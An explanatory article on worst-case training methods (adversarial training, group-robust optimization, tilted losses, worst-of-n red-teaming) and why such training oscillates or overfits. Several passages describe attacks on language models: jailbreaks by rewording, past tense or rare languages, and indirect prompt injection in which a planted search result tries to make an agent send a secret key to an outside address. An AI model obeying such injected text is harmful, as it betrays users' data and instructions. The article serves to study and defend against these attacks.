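# Training AI Models on the Worst Case: Adversarial Training, Group-Robust Training and Worst-of-n Red-Teaming

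## What is a worst-case objective, and how is a model trained on one?

Worst-case training is a family of methods that train a model to improve on the cases where it currently does worst, rather than to improve its average performance. Engineers use it mostly where someone may look for a model's failures. It hardens image classifiers against doctored pictures, and it hardens large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, against user messages and web pages written to make them disregard their instructions. A related branch involves no attacker and is used to raise a model's accuracy on the groups of data it handles badly. All of these methods use a worst-case objective, which is a training goal set by the highest loss over a set of inputs, attacks or groups instead of the average loss.

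Ordinary training is the place to start, because the worst-case version changes only one piece of it. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example, an input x with a correct answer y, a loss L measures how wrong the network's output is. For a classifier the loss is near zero when the network gives the right label a high probability, and it climbs as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, takes the average, moves every parameter slightly downhill and repeats. The goal is

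minimize over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

where N is the number of examples and each one counts for 1/N.

The average is a sensible goal when future inputs look like the training data and no one chooses them maliciously. But a high average can hide how badly a model does on slightly altered inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.2% of the test images right. When they shifted each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

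### The min-max objective and one round of training

Their remedy was to put a maximum inside the average:

minimize over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a limit ε. Minimizing a maximum is a much older idea than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. In training, an inner step searches S for the change that most increases the current model's loss, and an outer step updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed input. Training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail is called adversarial training.

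"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner step. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, PGD took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. For example, a pixel with a value of 120 in a photograph of a frog could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

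1. The search starts from a random allowed change. Say the pixel lands on 123.
2. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the parameters fixed. Suppose a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The pixel moves up by 2, to 125, and every other pixel moves by 2 in its own loss-raising direction at the same moment.
3. The program repeats this. The pixel goes to 127 and then to 129, which is over the limit, so the program clips it back to 128. This clipping is the "projection" in the name.
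4. After seven steps the search stops. The outer step now takes the altered picture, still labelled "frog", computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, averages over the batch and updates the network once.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the inner update compactly. With α for the step size, it amounts to

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x), −ε, +ε)

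When the same photograph comes up again in training, the search starts over against the updated network. Each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Step 4 needs justification because the worst δ depends on θ, so a step that lowers the loss at one δ might raise the maximum somewhere else. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory, justifies the step in the ideal case. For smooth functions, the gradient at the true maximum gives a direction that lowers the maximum itself. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since they have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

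How useful the objective is in practice depends on how good the inner search is. If the maximum loss were near zero, no change in S could fool the model, a guarantee that no list of known attacks can give. But PGD finds only a high point, which may not be the maximum. To see how much it might be missing, the same researchers restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other searches that follow gradients wouldn't find much higher losses, but it doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak, and it covers only small changes to small images. A weak search can also leave the model unprotected. Networks trained with a single large gradient step as the inner search learned to handle the narrow range of images it produced, but at the larger limits on the size of changes, they showed no robustness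 to PGD.

### What the maximum runs over

In the frog example, S was a small box of pixel values around a photograph. Language models require different sets, and the choice of set determines which failures training can address.

Training on worst-case input changes can be applied to language models as well as image classifiers, but the aim differs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, often by rewording the request or wrapping it in role-play. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an image classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly, whereas a language model under jailbreak should keep its output safe whatever the prompt. Their loss therefore compares a harmful answer with a refusal. The inner step looks for an input change that makes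 the harmful answer more probable relative to the refusal, and the outer step trains the model to do the reverse. A PGD search over text is awkward because words don't come in small increments, so many methods use a continuous attack, which alters the vectors that represent the words inside the model. This training is meant to stop disguised versions of a known harmful request, but it covers only inputs close to that request. Hu and colleagues attribute the success of crude tricks, such as putting the request in the past tense, to training sets whose prompts cover too little of natural language.

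Predefined groups of data suit a problem that needs no attacker. A model may learn a shortcut that works for most training examples and fails on the rest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the case of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other: in one popular dataset, words like "never" usually signal a contradiction, so a model can score well by spotting them and then miss the contradictions that lack them. With ordinary training on photographs of celebrities, their network identified hair colour with 94.8% average accuracy and only 41.1% in the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) takes the maximum over the groups:

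minimize over θ: max over groups g of the average loss within g

Group-robust training averages the loss within each group and then minimizes the highest of those averages, so an isolated bad example inside a group still gets averaged away. The alignment problem here is a model that has learned a shortcut instead of the task its trainers had in mind. Someone must suspect the shortcut beforehand and label the groups accordingly. Sagawa and colleagues accept this requirement because training against a much broader set of possible shifts can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to situations that will never arise.

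When nobody can write down the full set of possible attacks, developers train on sampled attacks instead. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does, and increasingly a second language model does the attacking. One of the main weaknesses it tests for is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source tries to override a model's legitimate instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, distinguishes direct injection, where a user's message tries to override a developer's higher-priority instructions, from indirect injection, where the attack is in material that an agent reads while working. This material can include emails, documents and code repositories (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In a typical exercise from OpenAI's work, the attacker is allowed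 to replace one search result and has to make the agent post a secret key to an outside address.

The pages that might achieve this don't all fit in a box around a harmless web page, so the attacker writes n candidates and the trainer keeps the most harmful one. This is called worst-of-n selection. The harm it measures is a maximum over a sample, so it usually falls short of the true worst case and rises with n and with the attacker's skill. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could revise its attempts after seeing the defender's responses succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

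### Why rare failures matter when someone is looking for them

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time. If a user keeps asking, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p = 1%, ninety attempts bring the chance to about 60%. If further training halves p, ordinary users meet half as many failures, and an attacker needs about 180 attempts to reach the same 60%. If attempts take little effort, the extra ones are only a minor obstacle, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

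The same researchers tried this on Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with 50 harmful requests in their original wording. In their main benchmark, plain requests never got a harmful response from this model. When they drew 100 responses to each request at a common default randomness setting, an automated judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. Picking the worst of 100 responses also picks out the judge's mistakes, and some of the outputs were incoherent or off-topic, so 50% may be too high, but it is hard to dispute that drawing more responses raised the success rate.

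Attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack makes the model fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals achieved, typically harmful requests answered, rather than attacks that worked. If K attempts are allowed per goal, one success is enough for the goal to count as achieved, so the rate means little unless K is reported with it. They give the example of Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for one method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the 31% came from a single response.

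The verdict also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four little-used languages and kept the best of the four results. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for substance. For one of their models, 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

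An attack's average success rate can stay flat while a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, on the Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 responses climbed with temperature. Many prompts had become less likely to succeed, while others had moved from practically zero to slightly above it, and a small chance per response becomes much larger over 49 tries.

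### Between the average and the maximum

A trainer doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. The expression

T · log(mean(exp(loss / T)))

runs smoothly from one to the other as the positive number T shrinks. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, who write t for 1/T, prove that it approaches the average loss when T is very large and the highest loss when T approaches zero. Raising losses to an exponential makes the big ones dominate the mean, and the logarithm brings the result back to the original scale. The gradient of the whole expression is a weighted average of the examples' own gradients, with each example weighted in proportion to exp(loss/T).

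Three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 make the effect visible.

| Objective | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weight on loss 0.5 | Weight on loss 2.0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| T = 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 1.73 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The formula can also be read in a way that connects it to the min-max objective. In this reading, an opponent shifts weight among the examples to maximize the weighted loss minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. The penalty is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Li and colleagues show that the maximum equals the formula exactly. At T = 1, the best weights give a weighted loss of 1.545 and a penalty of 0.315, and the difference is the 1.23 in the table. A smaller T lowers the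 penalty for any given shift in weight. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) apply an objective of this form to language models, arguing that a plain average gives rare but severe attacks too little emphasis.

As T falls, fewer examples drive each update. A common way to estimate how many effectively contribute is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights. For the three losses, this gives 3 under the average, about 1.8 at T = 1 and barely more than 1 at T = 0.25. One dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used has 4,795 photographs of birds, but its smallest group, waterbirds pictured on land, has only 56. Whenever that group has the highest loss, a pure maximum over groups takes its whole gradient from those 56 photographs. The min-max objective for images uses every photograph but only one altered version of each,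 and worst-of-n selection with n = 16 discards 15 of every 16 attacks. Relying on fewer examples makes labelling errors more harmful, because a mislabelled example also has a high loss and gets the same heavy weight as a genuine failure.

The examples with the most weight also change as the model changes. Suppose training on the third example lowers its loss from 2.0 to 0.4 but, as a side effect, raises the second's from 0.5 to 0.9. At T = 0.25, the second example's weight jumps from a fraction of one percent to 84%, and the next update focuses mostly on reducing its loss. Ordinary training would have kept all three weights at a third. Similarly, an attack prompt that worked an hour ago may now fail, and one that failed may now work, so the inner search has to run repeatedly. The weights shift more abruptly when T is smaller. For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single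 lowest point), Li and colleagues prove that the objective's maximum curvature grows in proportion to 1/T as T shrinks. A step of the same size is more likely to overshoot when the curvature is sharper.

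## Why does training on a shifting worst case oscillate?

An update can lower one loss and raise another. A simple example has a single parameter θ and two groups of data, whose losses are (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The best compromise is θ = 0, where both losses equal 1, because moving either way raises one of them.

Suppose training starts at θ = 0.1 with a step size of 0.2, and each update follows only the gradient of the higher loss. At the start, (θ − 1)² is 0.81 and (θ + 1)² is 1.21, so the first update uses (θ + 1)², whose slope is 2.2. This moves θ by 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, to −0.34. Now (θ − 1)² is the higher loss, at 1.80, and the next update moves θ back to 0.196. The next values are −0.282, 0.231 and −0.262, and θ ends up jumping between about 0.25 and −0.25. The higher loss at both points is 1.56, compared with 1.21 at the start.

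Ordinary training would settle at θ = 0, because it minimizes the average of the two losses, θ² + 1, and the slope of that average shrinks to zero as θ nears 0, so the updates shrink too. Worst-case training minimizes the higher of the two losses, which has a kink at 0. Its slope is about +2 just to the right and −2 just to the left, so the updates stay large however close θ gets to 0.

For a step size η below 0.5, the jumps settle at ±η/(1 − η), so smaller steps shrink them roughly in proportion. Smaller steps also slow the start. From θ = 3, reaching zero takes three updates with a step size of 0.2 and 34 with 0.02. Starting with large steps and then shrinking them gives most of both benefits. The maximum can also be softened with the exponential weights described earlier, where a larger T makes the groups count more equally.

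| Training rule | Where θ ends up | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loss only, step size 0.2 | ±0.25 | 1.56 |
| Higher loss only, step size 0.02 | ±0.02 | 1.04 |
| Soft weights, T = 1, step size 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Soft weights, T = 0.25, step size 0.2 | ±0.24 | 1.54 |

At T = 1 and θ = 0.1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, so the two gradients mostly cancel and θ moves to −0.019. At T = 0.25, the weights change so abruptly that the softening has little effect. With this step size, the oscillation dies out for any T above 0.5.

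Soft weights find the exact optimum here only because the example is symmetric. If the second loss were 4(θ + 1)², the lowest possible worst loss would be 1.78, at θ = −1/3. Training with T = 1 would settle near θ = −0.40, where the worst loss is about 1.97.

### Danskin's theorem, ties and inexact searches

Danskin's theorem, the justification for holding the worst case fixed during an update, has precise conditions. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in a closed and bounded set S, where g is continuous and has a gradient in θ that varies continuously. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then

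∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

and the gradient at the true worst case is the gradient of the worst-case loss. If several cases tie, the rate at which φ changes in a given direction is the largest of the rates for the tied cases. At θ = 0 in the two-group example, the tied gradients are −2 and +2, so a small move in either direction raises the worst loss.

Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that moving along this gradient raises the loss, but at a kink, moving the opposite way can raise it too. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) pointed out the error and gave a counterexample that works at every step size. Cevher, a co-author, explains the counterexample in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum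 game*. The loss is xδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step of any size against it moves x away from 0, where the worst-case loss is lowest.

For convex losses (bowl-shaped, like those of the two groups), the gradient at a tied worst case is still useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of the theorem for this case, in which the valid "subgradients" at a tie are all the weighted averages of the tied gradients. At θ = 0 these range from −2 to +2 and include 0, which correctly indicates that θ should not change. A subgradient step may temporarily raise the worst loss, but a small enough step brings the parameters closer to the optimum.

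Exact ties may be rare in a large network, but near-ties seem to be common. In Cevher's slides, searches from different starting points on the same image ended at clearly different changes with similarly high losses. Latorre and colleagues therefore propose computing the update from several worst cases at once. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training, and more stably. But the method did worse than ordinary PGD training on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, two standard components, which they say current theory can't explain.

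An inexact inner search is a more basic problem, because the theorem then no longer applies to the full worst-case loss. At θ = 0.5 the two groups' losses are 0.25 and 2.25. If the search wrongly returns the first group, the update moves θ to 0.7 and the worst loss rises to 2.89. At θ = 1 the same mistake gives a gradient of zero, so training stops with a worst loss of 4. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that poor inner solutions can produce misleading updates, but notes that people usually stop the search early anyway. One-step searches can also fail abruptly midway through training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

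Mądry and colleagues answer that the loss PGD finds is at least the true maximum over some smaller region of S, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is a fair defence of the method, but the guarantee is much weaker than one that covers all of S.

### Fitting each round's attacks too closely

Training can cycle even with a perfect inner search if the model adapts too fully to what the search returned. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. For example, a feature might average +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with an attacker who can shift it by 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and +0.01. A classifier fitted to the altered data gives it a negative weight.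 The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, so the averages become +0.03 and −0.03, and the next classifier restores the positive weight. The robust weight is zero, but this loop never settles on it.

They simulated about 2,000 such features alongside one that the attacker couldn't flip and that was right 70% of the time. The classifier trained in alternating rounds was 100% accurate on clean data and 0% accurate under attack. When they wrote the attacker's best response into the loss as a formula, so that the response changed along with the weights, both accuracies were 70%. Such a formula exists for linear models but not for deep networks.

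The number of gradient steps the model takes on each batch of attacks also matters. On images of the digits 0 and 1, a model trained by alternating, with one step per round, was about as robust as a model trained with the exact formula. With two steps per round, its accuracy under attack fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. PGD training, as described earlier, makes only one update before searching for new attacks, which is probably part of why Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

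### When the attacker learns by small steps

Unlike PGD, which starts a new search for every update, an attacker model carries over what it learned and improves gradually, which produces another kind of oscillation. The standard illustration is the game f(x, y) = xy, in which one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by moving alone, so this point is a Nash equilibrium.

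Let both players take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time:

x ← x − 0.1·y
y ← y + 0.1·x

The pair moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2). A positive y lowers x past zero, and the negative x then lowers y. Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

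Smaller steps help much less than they did with the two groups. With steps of 0.01 and ten times as many of them, the distance grows by only 5%, but the players still go round in circles. They also circle if they take turns, with y responding to the x that has just changed, and the distance stays between 0.98 and 1.03 indefinitely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a turn-taking scheme for language models, in which the defender stays frozen while the attacker trains and the two then swap. Circling could explain why attack success rose and fell in GPT-Red's training, though there are other possible explanations.

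Learning also cycles in other zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learning rules in which each player favours the options that have done best so far, with a penalty that keeps the choice from becoming too extreme. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players give every option some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds whichever penalty each player uses. The proof treats learning as continuous, so large steps can't be the cause.

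### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method breaks the cycle. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and then apply those gradients from the starting point. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The gradient there moves x to 0.99 in the first update, whereas the plain method leaves x at 1. Each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9901, so after 100 updates the distance is about 0.61 times what it was at the start.

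The trial step doubles the number of gradient computations. Optimistic methods avoid this by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. Each player moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. On xy, this also brings the distance to about 0.61 after 100 updates. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved that such a method converges in bilinear games, which have this product form, and *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that the convergence is exponentially fast.

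Daskalakis and colleagues tested a miniature generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces fake data and a second network is trained to distinguish it from real data. The generator only had to learn the mean of a distribution. Plain gradient training cycled at every step size. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra training for the second network narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it, while the optimistic method converged.

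Regularization can also damp the oscillation. If the x player has a penalty of 0.05x² and the y player a penalty of 0.05y², each plain simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.9901, the same factor as the extragradient method. Language-model training often includes a similar term, a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from a reference model. But a penalty centred on a point other than the equilibrium moves the equilibrium. If the x player's penalty is 0.05(x − 1)² instead, the game settles near (0.01, 0.10).

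### Averages, and the one model that gets deployed

In the two-group example, the average of +0.25 and −0.25 is the optimum. In the xy game, after 100 simultaneous steps from (1, 0), the latest point is 1.64 from the equilibrium, but the average of all the points visited is about 0.26 away, because errors on opposite sides of a loop cancel. After R rounds, the averaged parameters are provably within roughly 1/√R of an equilibrium if the loss is convex for the player who minimizes it and concave (an upside-down bowl) for the player who maximizes it, the parameters stay within bounds, and the step size is proportional to 1/√R. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that even in such games, gradient steps don't guarantee that the latest parameters will be near an equilibrium.

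A company usually deploys one model, often the latest. If training alternates between a model that blocks only role-play jailbreaks and one that blocks only jailbreaks in obscure languages, the latest model always misses one of the two attacks, and an attacker who tries both will get through. Picking one of the two models at random for each request helps only partly. It stops either attack half the time, so an attacker who tries the same attack twice gets through 75% of the time. It also requires storing and running every model, which is why Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, rule out averaging over past language models.

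Averaging the parameters into a single network would take little compute, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover deep networks. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a·b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the two sets of parameters gives a = b = 0, so the averaged model always outputs zero. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints may still work in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it, so it needs to be tested.

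### What changes with deep networks

Gradient descent on an ordinary loss, even one that isn't convex, generally comes to rest where the slope is zero. Min-max training lacks this assurance. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the cycling results to a large class of games that are neither convex nor concave. The remedies become less reliable as well, as Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*. They changed the xy game very slightly, to

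xy + 0.01·(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

The only point where both gradients vanish is still (0, 0). But as step sizes shrink towards zero, as the standard convergence theory requires, the plain, extragradient and optimistic methods can all end up on the same loop, about 1.15 from that point. Convergence on xy is therefore weak evidence that a method will converge on harder games.

Another of their examples has a stable solution, but an unstable loop around it repels approaching paths, so the methods are very unlikely to reach it. Averaging the path can mislead, since the average can settle at a point that isn't a solution. Training also estimates its gradients from small batches, and Hsieh and colleagues note that with this noise, extragradient and optimistic methods can fail to converge even on bilinear games, unless they come with extra measures such as specially chosen step sizes. These examples have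 only two parameters. Whether such loops trap real networks with billions of parameters was an open question, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that loops are the main cause of failed GAN training.

### Convergence results for language models

Most recent theory on language models concerns preference games, in which two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Combined human preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so there may be no single best answer to train towards. The goal is instead a model that wins at least half the time against any other. Several methods now have "last-iterate" convergence, meaning that the final model itself approaches this goal.

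Zhou and colleagues prove it for an extragradient method with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by the noise in the preference data. They then trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and its answers beat those of the starting model 77% of the time. The best rival method reached 73%, and so did a version of online mirror descent, which has a guarantee only for the average. The look-ahead step seems to have helped, but online mirror descent evidently produced a good final model without a guarantee for it. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every possible response, whereas a neural network shares its parameters among all of them.

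Two other results relax some of these conditions. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence in a more realistic setting with parametrized policies, and adds a stabilizing step because the analysis of plain self-play revealed a possible instability. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) removes the penalty and the bias it causes, but assumes the game has an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. This condition is demanding for a language model because every response must do equally well at such an equilibrium, so gibberish would have to win as often as a sensible answer.

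A convergence guarantee may not cover the model that training returns. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-play in which a model learns to tell expert answers from its own earlier ones. Its convergence bound is for the average over all rounds, but the algorithm returns the final model. The theory is weaker still for more than two players, where *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports no general guarantee that self-play reaches an equilibrium.

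Training an attacker against a defender also differs from a preference game in that it may not be zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models for the two roles and notes that the game is zero-sum only if their rewards are exact opposites. They aren't if the defender also earns reward for helping with harmless requests, so theorems about zero-sum games needn't apply. Developers can still check for cycling by saving attackers from earlier rounds and running them against each new defender. If an old attack starts to work again, a low success rate for the newest attacker is poor evidence that the defender has improved.

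## Why can robustness fall while training continues?

Adversarial training can make a model less robust even when nothing cycles and the loss on the training data keeps falling. Rice and colleagues documented this in 2020 by running Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the model misclassified 43.2% of the test images under a ten-step PGD attack. This robust error had risen to 51.4% by the end of training, although the model was still improving against the same attack on its training images.

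They called this robust overfitting. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem. They also continued training a publicly released robust model on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its robust error rose from 62.7% at the best checkpoint to an average of 85.5% over the last five epochs. Robust error in those epochs varied by roughly 9 points, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but 23 points is too large to be noise.

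Long training rarely does this kind of damage when the goal is to minimize average loss. Test performance usually keeps improving or levels off, even in networks large enough to memorize their training data. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reports that after five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset, twenty more left the language model's performance about the same.

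One reason for the difference is that robustness requires a safety margin as well as a correct answer. Suppose the prediction for a photograph flips only if its pixels change by at least 9, and the attacker may change them by up to 8. If further training moves the decision boundary 2 units closer, the model still classifies the original photograph correctly, but the attack now succeeds. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found this pattern in test images that a model classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The model still recognized the clean versions, but fitting noise in the training data had reduced their margins.

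### Early stopping and its rivals

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means attacking held-out images at each checkpoint and keeping the most robust model. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this purpose. With a smaller network, the checkpoint they picked had a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in the run.

Much of the apparent progress in newer algorithms had come from early stopping. TRADES, a leading method that penalizes changes in the model's predictions under attack, had reported a robust error of 43.4%, but that result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network and test attack.

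They then tried the standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network:

| Remedy | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error of the model returned |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Blanking out patches of images (cutout) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of images (mixup) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
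| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of the others clearly beat early stopping on its own. Penalizing large weights, which is crucial in group DRO, left a gap of almost nine points here. The extra images helped when combined with early stopping. The 40.2% error is probably a little too low, since it is the lowest test error at any checkpoint of a run whose error swung widely, but it is well below anything else in the table.

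Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the robust error curve, but the error still rose, and their best checkpoints were worse. Larger networks were more robust overall but still lost robustness late in training. A short schedule could end near the best point, but only if the number of epochs was chosen carefully, which amounts to early stopping decided in advance.

### Catastrophic overfitting

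Catastrophic overfitting, the failure of one-step searches mentioned earlier, destroys robustness within a single epoch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step search, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full limit, so each training update needs two gradient computations instead of the eight in seven-step PGD training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made FGSM training effective by starting the search from a random change. In 12 minutes they trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 46.1% accurate under a strong PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. But accuracy under PGD ended at zero when the FGSM search started from the unaltered photograph or took a step of 16 instead of 10.

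*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a training run in which robustness collapsed around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

A one-pixel example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose that brightening the pixel by d, up to a limit of 8, gives a loss of 0.1 + d − d²/8. The slope at d = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to d = 8, where the loss is back to 0.1. PGD moves in steps of 2 and stops at d = 4, where the loss is 2.1. The network looks robust when tested with FGSM, and FGSM training does nothing to lower the high loss around d = 4 because it never uses an image with d = 4.

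FGSM finds the true worst case if the loss is close to a straight line across the allowed range. This was a good approximation before robustness collapsed, when the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, but it broke down during the collapse. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every pixel by exactly the limit, which removes much of the variety, and robustness stayed at about 50.5%. They concluded that random starts help by making the average change smaller, which keeps it in the range where the straight-line approximation holds. FGSM with a step of 7 instead of 8 and no random start did about as well as the random-start version (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping). Random starts stopped working once the limit rose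 to 10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes a network when its gradient at a photograph points in a different direction from its gradient at a random point nearby.

The collapse is faster than epoch-by-epoch measurements suggest. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The rise makes sense because once the attack stops working, the network is effectively training on clean images. A running average of the network's weights kept its accuracy under PGD at 44–46% throughout. On the straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but robustness fell by about three quarters.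 Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust weights.

Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. He added it to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and none of the runs with resets collapsed. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints can therefore work in a deep network. But resets failed with plain FGSM training, which Pan attributes to a steady drift in the weights that eventually shifts the average too.

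Other recent papers propose different causes. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few parts of the input. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) suggests that the network treats the attack's pattern as a trigger, much as a network with a planted backdoor does. These accounts could all be partly right. Chance also matters, since one of three runs with identical settings collapsed in a control experiment in the 2025 paper.

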